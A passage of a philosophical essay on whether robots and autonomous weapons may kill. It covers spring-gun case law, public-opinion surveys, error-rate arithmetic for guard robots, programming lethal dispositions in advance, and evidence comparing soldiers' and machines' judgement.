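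The parent's good reason for installing the guard robot can likewise stand in for the reason the robot lacks. But the neighbour might install an identical robot because he wants a burglar to die, and it might save a visiting child in the same way. Anyone who thinks the killer's reasons affect what is permitted has to say that the parent's robot may shoot and the neighbour's may not, although both machines are doing the same thing to protect a child. They could reply that the neighbour should never have installed his robot, but it would still be hard to want it switched off while the intruder was taking aim.

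If the intruder is liable to be killed, the parent's general wish to stop attackers seems a good enough reason to kill him. A general wish to save lives is a less satisfactory reason for killing the workman on the side track, because someone who overrides an innocent person's right not to be killed ought to have weighed what that person stood to lose.

### Experiments on people's judgements

In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues ran two online experiments, with 316 participants in total, to test whether ordinary people apply the same standards to machines and human beings. Participants read about a train carrying four miners that had lost its brakes and would crash, killing them all, unless it was switched to a side track, where it would kill one miner. Some read that a repairman had to decide, others that a robot did. Participants more strongly expected the robot to sacrifice the one miner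 than they expected the repairman to do so, and they blamed the robot more than the repairman for doing nothing. They generally thought the repairman was permitted to throw the switch, but they blamed him more for throwing it than for leaving it alone.

Malle and colleagues then studied a military dilemma in *AI in the Sky* (2019). In three surveys, a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence agent could launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk killing a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. Of those asked, 72 per cent were comfortable making moral judgements about the artificial intelligence agent, and 51 per cent about the drone. These participants held the machines and the pilot to the same standard, and more than 80 per cent said that the agent should launch the missile.

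That agreement is limited because it excludes everyone who was unwilling to judge a machine morally, about half of the participants in the drone's case. Some of them may have agreed with Robillard that a machine makes no decisions to judge. The finding also differs from the 2015 result, in which people expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice someone. Malle and colleagues changed the setting, the victims and the risks between the experiments, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.

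Participants in the drone studies did blame people and machines differently, depending on whether the strike was launched or cancelled. Malle and colleagues suggest that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, which can justify his actions, and less readily see a machine that way. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz 2021), a review by two of the same researchers, adds that people imagine what it was like for a person to face the decision and make allowances for that, but cannot do the same for a machine.

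So people seem to care about a killer's reasons, but perhaps more when they assign blame than when they say what someone should do. Scanlon draws roughly this distinction. The pattern does not show that he is right, since participants may have answered the two questions differently because they were worded differently. Kneer and Christen's participants fit the same pattern, as they thought a massacre about equally wrong whether a pilot or a machine carried it out.

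### From early polls to the nine-country survey

In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans for the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons and 26 per cent supported them. The polling company Ipsos, working for opponents of the weapons, found 61 per cent opposed across 26 countries in late 2018 and again across 28 countries two years later. In 2016 another political scientist, Michael Horowitz, showed in experiments that Americans became much more favourable to the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them.

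All of these polls predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, after which drones were regularly in the news. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the most useful recent evidence, a survey that Ipsos carried out for the paper in January 2026. Ipsos asked 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, to rate six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite pictures to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

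The defence system was rated lowest in all nine countries. Support was lower for lethal uses than for others, and it fell most sharply when a use was both lethal and free of human oversight. Yet people did not reject the defence system outright. Its lowest average rating was 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7, in Britain. Jungherr and colleagues describe this as the only rating below the midpoint, which they give as 3.5, but the midpoint of that scale is 4. The British average was therefore just below the midpoint, and the other eight were at or above it.

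The survey also measured how strongly people objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. These objections barely predicted overall support for military AI, with a coefficient of −0.02, compared with 0.63 for the belief that AI benefits society. In an unplanned analysis of the defence system alone, Jungherr and colleagues found that principled objections predicted support more strongly, at −0.17, but still far less than the belief in AI's benefits, at 0.74. Surprisingly, people who thought AI more dangerous were slightly more willing to let armies use it, perhaps because they did not want their own side to be without it.

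The wording probably made the defence system sound more acceptable, because it described a defensive weapon and referred to "enemy units" without saying that people would die. Jungherr and colleagues expect a question about an offensive weapon to show a stronger link with principled objections. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where many people have more direct experience of such weapons.

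### What public opinion can show

None of these studies shows whether a machine may kill. If 61 per cent of people oppose autonomous weapons, the other 39 per cent are not necessarily wrong. But philosophers on every side of this debate appeal to what most people think about trolleys, intruders and murderous truck drivers, and they can be factually wrong about what most people think. If an argument starts from the claim that everyone finds killing by machine repugnant, the nine-country survey is evidence against that claim.

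The ratings also don't show why people object. Someone who rates the defence system at 2 may believe that no machine should ever take a life, or may expect this one to hit a school bus. To separate these objections, researchers would have to describe a parent and a robot who shoot the same liable man, stipulate that neither could have made a mistake, and ask people whether the robot's shot was wrong. None of the studies described here did this. Even then, the results would depend on people accepting the stipulation, which many would find hard.

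Public opinion matters more directly to the Holy See's argument from the Martens clause, which appeals to the public conscience. If "public conscience" means what most people currently think, governments could cite the Ipsos polls of 2018 and 2020 against the weapons, but the lukewarm answers of 2026 would weaken their case. Horowitz argued in 2016 that it was too early to say the weapons offended the public conscience. An appeal that depends on polls can also fail for bad reasons, for example if a frightening war makes people less scrupulous.

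If "public conscience" instead means people's considered moral judgement, a survey is only weak evidence of it, because most respondents spend only a few seconds on each question. Better evidence might come from assemblies of citizens who hear the arguments, question soldiers and engineers, and then vote. Even that vote would settle at most what the clause requires, because a treaty can make the public's judgement legally important without making it correct.

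### What would change each side's mind

Those who think a killer's reasons are irrelevant to permissibility should reconsider if someone can describe two killings of people liable to be killed in which the killer's attitude alone plainly makes one wrong. The two cases must match in every other way, including what each killer would have done had the facts been different. The employer who discriminates shows that attitude alone can make a hiring decision wrong. No case of defensive killing has yet been as persuasive, because a killer's hatred nearly always raises the suspicion that the killer would have shot even if the facts had been different.

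The case of a policewoman who sees the neighbour taking aim tests the view that a killing is permissible only if the killer has the right reasons. She knows that he hates the intruder and does not care about the child. She has no gun, but she could knock his arm aside. She ought to let him fire, which is at least puzzling if his shot is impermissible. Defenders of the view could reply that she may welcome the result of a wrongful act without approving of the act. But if she would also be right to shout "Shoot!", it is hard to see in what sense he must not. She would have as much reason to leave the guard robot switched on.

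## Whether permission to kill can be given to a device in advance

The policewoman can see the man with the gun, but the parent who installed the guard robot had to decide months beforehand, without seeing anyone, what sort of person it should shoot. Householders made this kind of decision long before software existed, when they rigged guns to fire at burglars in their absence, and judges have had to rule on what householders may do.

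### Guns that fire when nobody is there

English law once tolerated spring guns, which fire when someone disturbs a wire. In 1820 a court held that a trespasser who knew a wood had spring guns could not sue after accidentally treading on a wire. Justice Burke (1974), in *People v. Ceballos*, writes that the decision caused such a protest that a statute reversed it seven years later. The statute made it a crime to set a spring gun with intent to cause serious injury, except to protect a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise.

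Holbrook, the defendant in the next year's *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), grew valuable tulips in a walled garden about a mile from his home. After thieves took flowers and roots worth more than £20, he set a spring gun there, with wires across the paths. Bird, who was nineteen according to Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, went in to fetch a stray peafowl, and the gun wounded him badly above the knee. The court held Holbrook liable because he had given no warning. Mr Justice Burrough reasoned more generally that even if Holbrook had been in the garden, he would have had no right to detain Bird, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly".

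The best-known American case is Katko v Briney, which the Supreme Court of Iowa decided in 1971. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty, boarded-up farmhouse that thieves had broken into several times. They fixed a shotgun to a bed, pointed it at the bedroom door and ran a wire from the doorknob to the trigger. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at his wife's suggestion. Marvin Katko, who had stolen from the house before, opened the door, and the shot badly wounded his leg. He pleaded guilty to petty larceny and paid a $50 fine, then sued the Brineys and won $30,000.

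According to Legal Dictionary's *Katko v. Briney*, the court upheld the award because human life far outweighs an interest in personal property. Chief Justice Moore said at the outset that the case did not concern a man's right to protect his home and family, since the Brineys lived several miles away.

Don Ceballos lived above a garage in San Anselmo, California. He kept about $2,500 worth of property in the garage and sometimes slept there. In 1970, after someone had stolen his tools and later tried to force the garage doors, he mounted a loaded pistol inside and wired it to one of the doors. Two days later, two boys aged sixteen and fifteen came to the house while he was out. Neither had a gun or a knife. When the older boy removed the lock with a crowbar and pulled the door open, the pistol shot him in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and the Supreme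 Court of California unanimously upheld the conviction.

### The owner who might have been present

Ceballos argued that he could lawfully have shot the boy if he had been at home, so he could lawfully use a device to do it. This is the converse of Burrough's maxim, and several American courts had accepted it. Under their rule, the owner of a trap gun is not liable if the intrusion would in fact have justified the owner in using deadly force had he been present.

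A householder who is present usually has a defence if they reasonably but mistakenly believed an intruder was dangerous. Under the Restatement, a standard summary of the American law of civil wrongs, the owner of a device has a defence only if the intruder really was dangerous. Anyone who sets a gun to fire in their absence therefore bears the risk that it will shoot someone harmless.

The California court refused to adopt the rule in criminal cases. A deadly device endangers children, firemen and police officers as well as burglars. An owner who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, whereas such devices are "without mercy or discretion". The rule also makes guilt depend on luck. A man who wires a pistol to his garage door can't know whether the next person to open it will be a murderer or a boy with a crowbar, so the rule can't help him decide whether to set the gun.

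Ceballos would have lost even under the rule he wanted, because Burke held that a burglary does not justify deadly force if it threatens nobody's life. The boys' burglary threatened nobody's life, since they were the only people on the premises.

Iowa's legislators have since gone further than its judges. Under the Iowa Code's *Defense of property* section, protecting property does not justify a spring gun left "unattended and unsupervised". The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set a gun or trap anywhere if it can seriously injure the person who springs it. It lists no exception for a house with children asleep in it. A lawyer for the parent might argue that nobody "springs" a robot that looks at people before it fires, but the parent would be unwise to rely on this.

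### If the device can tell people apart

Meyerowitz (2019), in *the Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, reconsiders Katko in light of modern machines. Some of the judges' objections to trap guns would not apply to a good robot. It could usually tell a fireman from a burglar, which a tripwire cannot do. It could also shout a warning, wait for an intruder to drop his gun, and refuse to fire when the house was empty and only property was at risk.

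The court's point about presence is harder to answer. The parent can program the robot to hold fire if the intruder lowers his gun, but may not have considered that the intruder could be a brother who was supposed to be abroad, or that the gun could be part of a costume. A better robot could handle more of these possibilities, but no one could list them all in advance.

The point about luck applies to the robot as much as to the pistol, because the parent still has to decide without knowing who will come. But people make many decisions on the basis of risk, and the law often judges them by the risk they took. It can forbid drunk driving, for example, even when no accident follows. The parent should therefore want to know how likely the robot is to shoot the right person.

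### A very accurate robot that shoots mostly innocent people

Suppose that people enter houses with guard robots 1,000,000 times, and that 100 of these entrants are attackers who mean to kill. The robots are accurate. They shoot 99 per cent of the attackers and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. They therefore shoot 99 attackers and about 1,000 other people, so roughly 91 per cent of those they shoot are innocent. (Some may be burglars, but none was going to kill anyone.)

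Although an error rate of one in a thousand sounds low, a robot guarding a household with ten entries a day, or 3,650 a year, would shoot three or four innocent people every year, most of them probably relatives and friends. Even if every attacker would have killed a child, the robots would save 99 children but kill 1,000 innocent people, which would not be the lesser evil.

In general, let *p* be the share of entrants who are attackers, *s* the share of attackers the robot shoots, and *f* the share of other entrants it shoots. Attackers make up *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*) of the people it shoots. With the figures above, about one entrant in a thousand would have to be an attacker for attackers to make up half of those shot, which is ten times the proportion in the example.

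The parent can raise that proportion without improving the software. Suppose the robot can fire only after someone has forced a door or window at night, which happens in 2,000 of the million entries, including those by all 100 attackers. It would still shoot 99 attackers, but only about two other people. It would hardly ever shoot anyone else in a place where nine entrants in ten are attackers, such as a passage into a besieged fort.

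| Where and when the robot can fire | Entries | Attackers among them | Attackers shot | Innocent people shot | Share of victims who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any entry | 1,000,000 | 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 91% |
| Forced entry at night | 2,000 | 100 | 99 | 2 | 2% |
| Forced entry at night, with 5% errors | 2,000 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 49% |
| A place where most entrants attack | 1,000 | 900 | 891 | 0.1 | 0.01% |

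The third row shows why the second may be misleading. A robot that makes one mistake in a thousand among all visitors may make many more among people who break windows at night, because a fireman with an axe or a drunk neighbour looks more like a murderer than a postman does. If it shoots 5 per cent of the innocent people in this group, about half of its victims are innocent again. A manufacturer who tested the robot on ordinary visitors would not discover this higher error rate.

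### When a machine may do what a person may not

The courts that accepted Ceballos's rule assumed that a device may do only what its owner would be permitted to do if present. In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) reject a general version of this assumption, which they call the Reduction to Acts Thesis: people may program a machine to do something in a given situation if and only if an impartial person would be permitted to do it in that situation.

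Their main reason is that programming an act is different from performing it. Someone who programs a car to brake for pedestrians gives it a disposition to brake, which it may act on several times or never. It can be right to create a disposition even when it would be wrong to do what the disposition leads to.

This can happen when other people know what the machine will do. Suppose a police department replaces its hostage negotiators with robots that immediately attack and kill both kidnappers and hostages, and makes sure everyone knows. If the threat stops people from taking hostages, nobody dies. But if a kidnapping did occur, it would seem wrong for an officer to steer a robot into the building to kill everyone involved. Francis and Karhu argue similarly that a country might be permitted to build a machine that would destroy the world in response to a nuclear attack, provided its rivals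 were certain to act rationally and nothing could go wrong.

The argument depends heavily on those provisos. Suppose 20 hostages a year die when police use negotiators, and that using robots instead cuts kidnappings to three a year, with four hostages in each, all of whom the robots kill. The policy saves eight lives a year, but the police have killed 12 people who threatened nobody, and negotiators might have brought most of them out alive. At the house, a sign on the gate might deter burglars, and Holbrook's garden should have had one, but a drugged man might not read it and a small child couldn't.

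The other argument depends on not knowing who will be harmed. Three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, have the same disease and different blood types. The disease will take one of three equally likely forms, each sparing a different patient and killing the other two. A drug reverses the outcome, killing the patient who would have lived and saving the two who would have died. The doctors must give it to everyone or to no one.

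If the doctors know that the disease has spared Bianca, giving the drug means killing her to save the others, which most people think is wrong. If they don't know which form the disease has taken, the drug reduces each patient's risk of death from two in three to one in three, and giving it seems permissible. If they have to program a medical robot before the disease takes any form, they are just as ignorant, so they may program it to give the drug. By the time the robot does so, somebody could know which patient the drug will kill, and a doctor who knew that would not be permitted to give it.

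Francis and Karhu reject the argument that the doctors should refuse the drug now because they already know they would refuse it whichever form the disease took. They think the same argument would require anyone who puts one life above any number of headaches to stop aspirin deliveries, since the lorries are bound to kill a few people. They also imagine dividing the drug into three doses, one for each patient. Ali's dose halves his risk of death and does nothing to anyone else, so the doctors should give it to him. The same is true of Bianca's and Annabelle's doses, and giving all three has the same effect as giving the original drug.

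The philosopher Johann Frick would object that a procedure must be justifiable to each person at every stage, even if a machine carries out some of them. He imagines an automatic process that chooses ten of a hundred paralysed children by lottery and kills them in medical experiments to cure the other ninety. Each child might have reason to accept the gamble in advance, but the process still seems monstrous. Francis and Karhu reply that only human choices need justifying. Once people have justified programming the machine and switching it on, nothing is left to justify when it kills. They think that if the experiment is wrong, it is wrong because it kills children to use their bodies. It would seem equally wrong to kill ten at random and experiment on them afterwards.

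They may be right about the machine, but their reply leaves out the people near it. If a nurse can unplug the medical robot after learning that the disease has spared Bianca, she needs a reason to leave it running. It would be absurd to program a robot that someone ought to stop later. They suggest limiting their claim to machines that nobody can stop. They also suggest that having taken a fair gamble can make it permissible to let the gamble run, just as people may stick to the result of a lottery. The second solution is much better for machines that kill, because the first gives people a reason to remove the off switch.

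A more serious limitation of the medical argument is that it requires everyone at risk to gain from the program. The three patients all gain, but the postman runs a small risk each morning for the sake of someone else's child. Civilians in an enemy town don't usually gain from the weapons sent against it either, unless the army would otherwise have used something worse. So the argument seems sound, but it does little to justify most autonomous weapons.

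### Eggert's worry about forbidden acts

Eggert is troubled by what Francis and Karhu welcome. She worries that people could make a forbidden act permissible by handing it to a machine, as with the robot that pushes the heavy man off the footbridge. The difference between killing someone and letting him die may also lie partly in the killer's attitude, which a machine lacks.

Looking at the deployer's intentions resolves the footbridge case, but the worry returns in a wider form with the reply to Frick, because on that reply nothing needs to be justified at the moment of death. Eggert suggests focusing instead on the victims' rights, for example by programming weapons never to kill civilians. The postman's right not to be killed is just as strong when his killer has no mind. But such a rule would also stop a machine from turning the trolley, so people who accept lesser-evil killings need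 a more complex one.

The medical robot is less troubling than a robot on the footbridge because its permission to kill is based on the patients' own prospects. A program should not make a killing permissible merely because it spares a human being from pulling the trigger.

### A robot that favours one child

The Reduction to Acts Thesis concerns an impartial person, but few people want parents to be impartial. Suppose a gunman threatens a parent's child and another child, and the robot can shield only one of them. The parent may shield their own child first, and seems equally entitled to program the robot to do so, because their bond with the child gives them the same reason months beforehand as it would at the time. On the view that the deployer is the one who acts, it doesn't matter that the robot has no bond with either child.

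Making the robot fire sooner is different, because it endangers people who would otherwise be safe. Suppose a more sensitive setting would stop all 100 attackers in the million entries instead of 99, but raise the error rate from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The robot would stop one more attacker and shoot about 1,000 more innocent people. A parent who fires too soon in the hallway has at least some reason to think their child is in danger at that moment, whereas a parent adjusting the robot in advance knows only that one entrant in 10,000 is an attacker. That danger is too small to justify the more sensitive setting, even if parents may give extra weight to their own children.

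If every parent chose the nervous setting, children would be less safe, because they also visit houses guarded by other families' robots. The setting reduces the risk from an attacker by about one in a million for each entry at home, but raises a visiting child's risk of being shot by one in a thousand for each visit next door. Parents who thought about this would therefore want a law against the setting.

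Eggert discusses a similar conflict over self-driving cars. Individuals may, within limits, put their own lives first, but a state has to value all its citizens' lives equally, so it might forbid a car to do for its passengers what they would be permitted to do for themselves. The case for such a law is stronger when a company sells many copies of the same machine. Talbot and colleagues argued in 2017 that programmers could sometimes ignore moral constraints because the situations in which they matter are so rare. Francis and Karhu point out that if each car has a one in 10,000 chance of meeting such a situation, a company that sells 100,000 cars can be almost certain that at least one will. Similarly, a parent may reasonably regard a mistake by one robot as unlikely, but the manufacturer can't assume that none of the robots it sells will make one.

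### Fixing the sacrifice in advance

A state that values everyone equally might still want to settle in advance who should die in an emergency. Francis and Karhu cite an example from Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, in which a community fits its ambulances with an automatic braking system that will not stop for a pedestrian when stopping would result in the deaths of a greater number of patients on board. The system could improve everyone's chances of survival, as judged before anyone knows who will be a patient and who a pedestrian, but it seems wrong. It also seems wrong to build a machine that selects healthy people and kills them for their organs, although under certain conditions this would improve everyone's chances too.

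Some writers appear willing to accept any policy that is in everyone's interest beforehand. Francis and Karhu claim only that this counts in its favour. Their weaker claim seems right, because the organ machine shows how much else can count against such a policy.

A state must distinguish a rule that leaves the victim's identity open from one that picks out a group. If its machines followed a rule to sacrifice prisoners, or people over seventy, nobody could truthfully tell those people that they had the same chance as everyone else. A rule that sounds neutral can have the same problem. An automatic switch that always turns a runaway trolley towards fewer people improves the chances of survival for railway workers who are equally likely to be on either track, but it only adds to the risk for a man whose job is to work alone on the siding.

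Germany's constitutional court did not allow a minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent people on board. A defender of a system that shoots down such planes automatically could argue that nobody knows who the passengers will be when the state programs it. This probably would not have persuaded the judges, who refused to treat boarding a plane as agreeing to such a death. The program would also lack information that a minister might have on the day, such as whether the passengers were about to overpower the hijackers.

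### Time, place and target

The parent's permission to defend the child seems to extend to the robot only under two conditions. When the parent arms the robot, the risk to innocent people must be low enough to justify arming it, which is roughly what the court in Ceballos's case thought an owner should consider. When the robot fires, the facts must be ones that would permit the parent to fire. A pistol wired to a door fails the first condition even if the person it kills turns out to be a murderer. If a carefully limited robot shoots the postman, it fails the second, though the parent may not be to blame.

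Both conditions are easier to meet when little time passes between arming and firing. A parent who arms the robot at bedtime knows who is in the house and who is coming home late. Six months later there may be a lodger with a key. The permission should therefore lapse unless the parent renews it, and lapse at once when the house is empty, because there is nobody to defend. If there is time to wake the parent before the child is in danger, the robot should do that instead of shooting. A commander's knowledge also goes out of date. If 10,000 refugees walk into a valley where there were only soldiers the week before, a weapon with an error rate of 0.1 per cent will shoot about ten of them.

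A parent who arms a robot should do so in a place that innocent people seldom enter, and those who might enter should have a warning they can understand. For example, a locked nursery at three in the morning is a better place than a front door in the afternoon. The parent also needs evidence about the robot's errors among the people who come there, since its record elsewhere may be misleading.

Whoever gives the permission should define the target by what makes someone liable to be killed, not by something that often accompanies it. "A man pointing a gun at the child" comes close to doing this. "An armed stranger" could also describe a policeman, and "someone who has broken a window" could also describe a fireman. The robot must also keep checking the target until the moment it fires, because it may not shoot a man who surrenders.

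If a robot meets these conditions, its shooting a man who is about to murder the child is not wrong merely because the parent gave the instruction in advance. A program that will kill people who are not liable needs more justification. Ali, Bianca and Annabelle could each accept the medical robot for their own sake, before anyone knew which of them it would kill. A state that programs a machine to kill innocent people should be able to offer each of them a similar justification, and in war it hardly ever can.

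## Whether people or machines judge better who may be killed

To meet the conditions for firing at a man in the hallway, a parent or a guard robot must correctly judge who he is, whether he is about to kill anyone, whether a milder response would stop him, and whether the shot would endanger anyone else. They must also notice if he gives up or is too badly hurt to go on. A person or a machine can be good at one of these judgements and very bad at another, so the claim that one judges better overall is too crude to test.

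Supporters of autonomous weapons tend to cite soldiers' worst conduct, while opponents cite their best. These examples don't show how often soldiers judge correctly who may be killed, and there is even less evidence on machines.

### From submarines to surrender

Machines do best when the target gives off a distinctive signal and few innocent things resemble it. In a talk transcribed in the Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, gave the example of a robotic vessel hunting submarines. A large metal object it detects deep under water is presumably not a school or a hospital, although it may be a friendly submarine. Israel's Harpy drone can search hundreds of kilometres for enemy radars by detecting the signals they give off. But the signal does not show who is next to the radar,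 so the drone may identify the radar correctly without any information about the people it will kill.

Scharre added in 2018 that image-recognition software could already beat people at identifying objects in benchmark tests, and the software has improved greatly since. But a high score on a fixed set of pictures is a poor guide to how well the software will work with smoke, camouflage or a dirty lens. Wood and Rebera worry that armies won't know what kinds of mistake opaque systems make. An army that doesn't know this can't tell in which conditions it should avoid using the software. Testers would have to vary the conditions deliberately, for example by filming the same men at noon and at dusk, first with rifles and then with spades.

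Recognising a threat is harder than recognising an object. In the Afghan mountains, Scharre often saw men who were not fighters but carried guns to protect their property from bandits. A perfect rifle detector would have flagged them all. It would also have missed a man with a suicide vest under his coat, though Scharre admits that soldiers, too, struggle to tell such a man from someone approaching to ask a question.

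The laws of war forbid attacks on people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Programmers could tell a machine to spare anyone who raises his arms and waves a white cloth, but Scharre pointed out that the enemy might not know this signal or might use a different one. Enemies who did know it could pretend to surrender and advance in safety. He thought that people could see through such a trick, because they understand what other people intend, but that machines could not. He said that even the programs that beat people at poker did it by calculating odds very precisely, not by working out who was bluffing.

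That argument is weaker now, because a language model can explain a feigned surrender described to it in writing. Spotting one through a drone's camera within a few seconds is a different task, and we can't tell from Scharre's 2018 remarks whether a current weapon could do it. A robot with nobody to protect could also let the man keep coming, as at the checkpoint.

Haines, the Red Cross legal adviser, raised this doubt more recently, telling NPR in November 2026 that machines do not understand "the contextual signals" as a person does, and that the risk of misidentifying targets is therefore "incredibly high" (WGCU). For example, a man lying still beside a rifle may be dead, unconscious or taking aim, and a soldier might decide which by remembering that a shell landed there a minute ago. Haines was warning of a risk rather than reporting test results. According to Anews, the ICRC's other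 reason for doubt is that people find it difficult to predict and limit what autonomous weapons will do, which makes it difficult to comply with the rules protecting civilians.

Whether a machine can use a milder means than killing depends partly on how its makers equipped it. A drone that carries only a bomb cannot detain anyone, even if its software correctly identifies that detention would be enough. A soldier can nearly always try to stop someone with his voice or his hands.

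The last judgement, weighing harm to others, is the hardest to score. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. Researchers could give a language model a written account of a planned attack and compare its verdict on proportionality with those of military lawyers. But lawyers disagree about such cases, so a high score would show only that the model agrees with most of them, not that it is right. The test would also skip much of the assessment, because whoever wrote the account would already have counted the people in the building.

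Arkin predicted in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines would eventually outdo soldiers at these judgements. He expected them to have better sensors, including radar that works through walls, and to combine information from many sources faster than a person can. But he listed two tasks among the "daunting problems remaining", telling combatants from noncombatants and putting the laws of war into a form that machines could reason with. He wrote that it was too early to say whether the project would succeed. Arkin, Scharre and Haines all give reasons to expect machines to do well or badly, but none gives an error rate for a machine.

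### What soldiers reported in Iraq

Arkin claims only that machines can behave better than soldiers, not that they will be perfect, so his case depends on how soldiers behave. His main evidence is a survey that the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team carried out in Iraq between late August and early October 2006. The team collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. This was its first survey to ask about battlefield ethics.

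Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that "All noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect", as the statement is worded in the Los Angeles Times article *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. In both groups, 17 per cent thought that soldiers should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. About four in ten would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life. Over a quarter of each group had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite having received ethics training.

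*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) compares the soldiers' answers with those from a larger survey the following year. Rules of engagement are an army's orders about when its troops may use force.

| What soldiers reported | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Had insulted or cursed noncombatants to their faces | 37% | 34% |
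| Had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
| Had hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| Members of their unit ignored the rules of engagement | 6% | 5% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant | 36% | 34% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 44% | 41% |

Published figures differ on how many soldiers would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Arkin writes that 45 per cent did not agree that they would, which leaves 55 per cent who did, but Warner and colleagues count only 44 per cent. Someone may have reversed the figure, or the army may have adjusted its percentages before publishing them. *Warfare* restates Arkin's figure as up to 45 per cent who "would not report" such a comrade. That is a stronger claim, because the soldiers who did not agree may include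 some who were unsure what they would do.

*Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) reports that 10 per cent of the troops admitted mistreating noncombatants, which meant stealing from them, damaging their property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking them. The army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, was too reassuring when she told reporters that the troops who had bad thoughts had not acted on them, since at least some evidently had. But she was right that attitudes and acts are different, and that many more soldiers said that torture should be allowed than can have tortured anyone.

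A more serious limit of the survey, for comparing soldiers with machines, is that none of the misconduct Arkin cites from it is a killing. A soldier who kicks a shopkeeper may still be very good at telling a shopkeeper from a gunman, and a polite soldier may be bad at it. The survey is evidence that many soldiers were angry and contemptuous, which might well affect whom they shot, but it does not measure how often they shot the wrong person. It also covers one army in one war twenty years ago, and relies on soldiers to report their own offences.

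Arkin argues that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people, even with training, to follow the laws of war amid the horror of battle. Warner and colleagues found some evidence against this. In the winter of 2007–08 an American division in Iraq gave its soldiers 60 to 90 minutes of ethics training, in which their own commanders led discussions of clips from war films. The researchers surveyed soldiers from one brigade of about 3,500 before and after the training. The share who reported destroying property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 per cent of 397 to 5.0 per cent of 421. The share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent.

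Every soldier in the division was meant to have the training, so the researchers had no untrained group to compare with, and a change in the fighting may explain some of the improvement. Soldiers may also be more inclined to give the right answers when their commanders have just told them what those are. Still, the result suggests that training can raise the standard of human conduct that machines have to beat. If an hour's discussion can halve misconduct, an army that wants to protect civilians should compare the machine with soldiers who have had that discussion.

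Warner and colleagues also found that the amount and intensity of combat predicted misconduct better than anything else they measured. Post-traumatic stress made no significant difference once they controlled for combat. This supports Arkin's view that battle itself makes people behave worse, and a machine would not grow angry after losing a friend.

Some of Arkin's other evidence counts against his argument. He cites a claim from the Second World War, which historians have since questioned, that only 15 per cent of the American infantrymen interviewed had fired at the enemy during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the chance. He also cites a study of the Korean War in which half the fighter pilots never fired their guns. Arkin presents these men as failing at their job, and from a general's point of view they were. But if the figures are even roughly right, many people are very reluctant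 to kill, and that reluctance protects people who should not be shot as well as legitimate targets.

### The girl with the goats

The best-known story of a soldier's restraint is Scharre's own, which Burt (2018), in *Book review*, dates to 2004. Scharre was with a Ranger sniper team on a mountaintop near the Afghan border with Pakistan, watching for Taliban fighters. At sunrise, the soldiers found that they were badly hidden. A girl of five or six came out from the nearby village with a couple of goats and walked in a wide circle around them, looking at them. She had a radio and was reporting their position. Some time after she left, Taliban fighters arrived and a gunfight followed.

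Scharre believes that the laws of war would have allowed his team to shoot the girl, because she was scouting for the enemy and the law sets no minimum age for combatants. Nobody suggested shooting her. When the soldiers later discussed what to do in a similar situation, they talked about catching the person and searching for a radio. Scharre concludes that a machine programmed to follow the laws of war would have killed the girl.

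The conclusion is too strong. As Scharre describes it, the law permits but does not require soldiers to shoot an enemy scout. A machine that attacked everyone the law allowed would have killed the girl, but one with an added rule against shooting small children would have spared her and still complied with the law. Programmers could have foreseen the dilemma and put it on their list, since Warner and colleagues mention that writers on military ethics had already discussed whether soldiers on a secret mission may shoot a child who might give them away.

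It is also unclear when the soldiers realised that the girl had been using a radio. In the Carnegie Council talk Scharre says that they realised it "later", while Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* reports that they realised it soon after they saw her. If they understood only after she had gone, they did not knowingly spare a scout. Their later discussion is then the better evidence, because by that time they knew what such a child could do and still looked for a milder way to deal with one.

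The story impresses people because the soldiers did not need a rule. Wood and Rebera describe good judgement as the ability of a well-trained person of good character to see what a situation requires without working it out from principles. They think machines cannot match this ability because a military system may correctly identify a lawful target but miss other reasons not to attack, and nobody can train it on every factor that might matter. They add that if people could write this ability down as rules, someone would probably have programmed it already.

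But people's inability to state how they judge does not show that a machine cannot learn to judge similarly. Systems that learn from examples already do many things that nobody could write down as rules, as Wood and Rebera's own account of opaque systems implies. People can also see a situation wrongly without stopping to think. The soldiers who regarded every noncombatant as an insurgent presumably thought they were seeing the situation correctly.

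### Petrov's ten minutes

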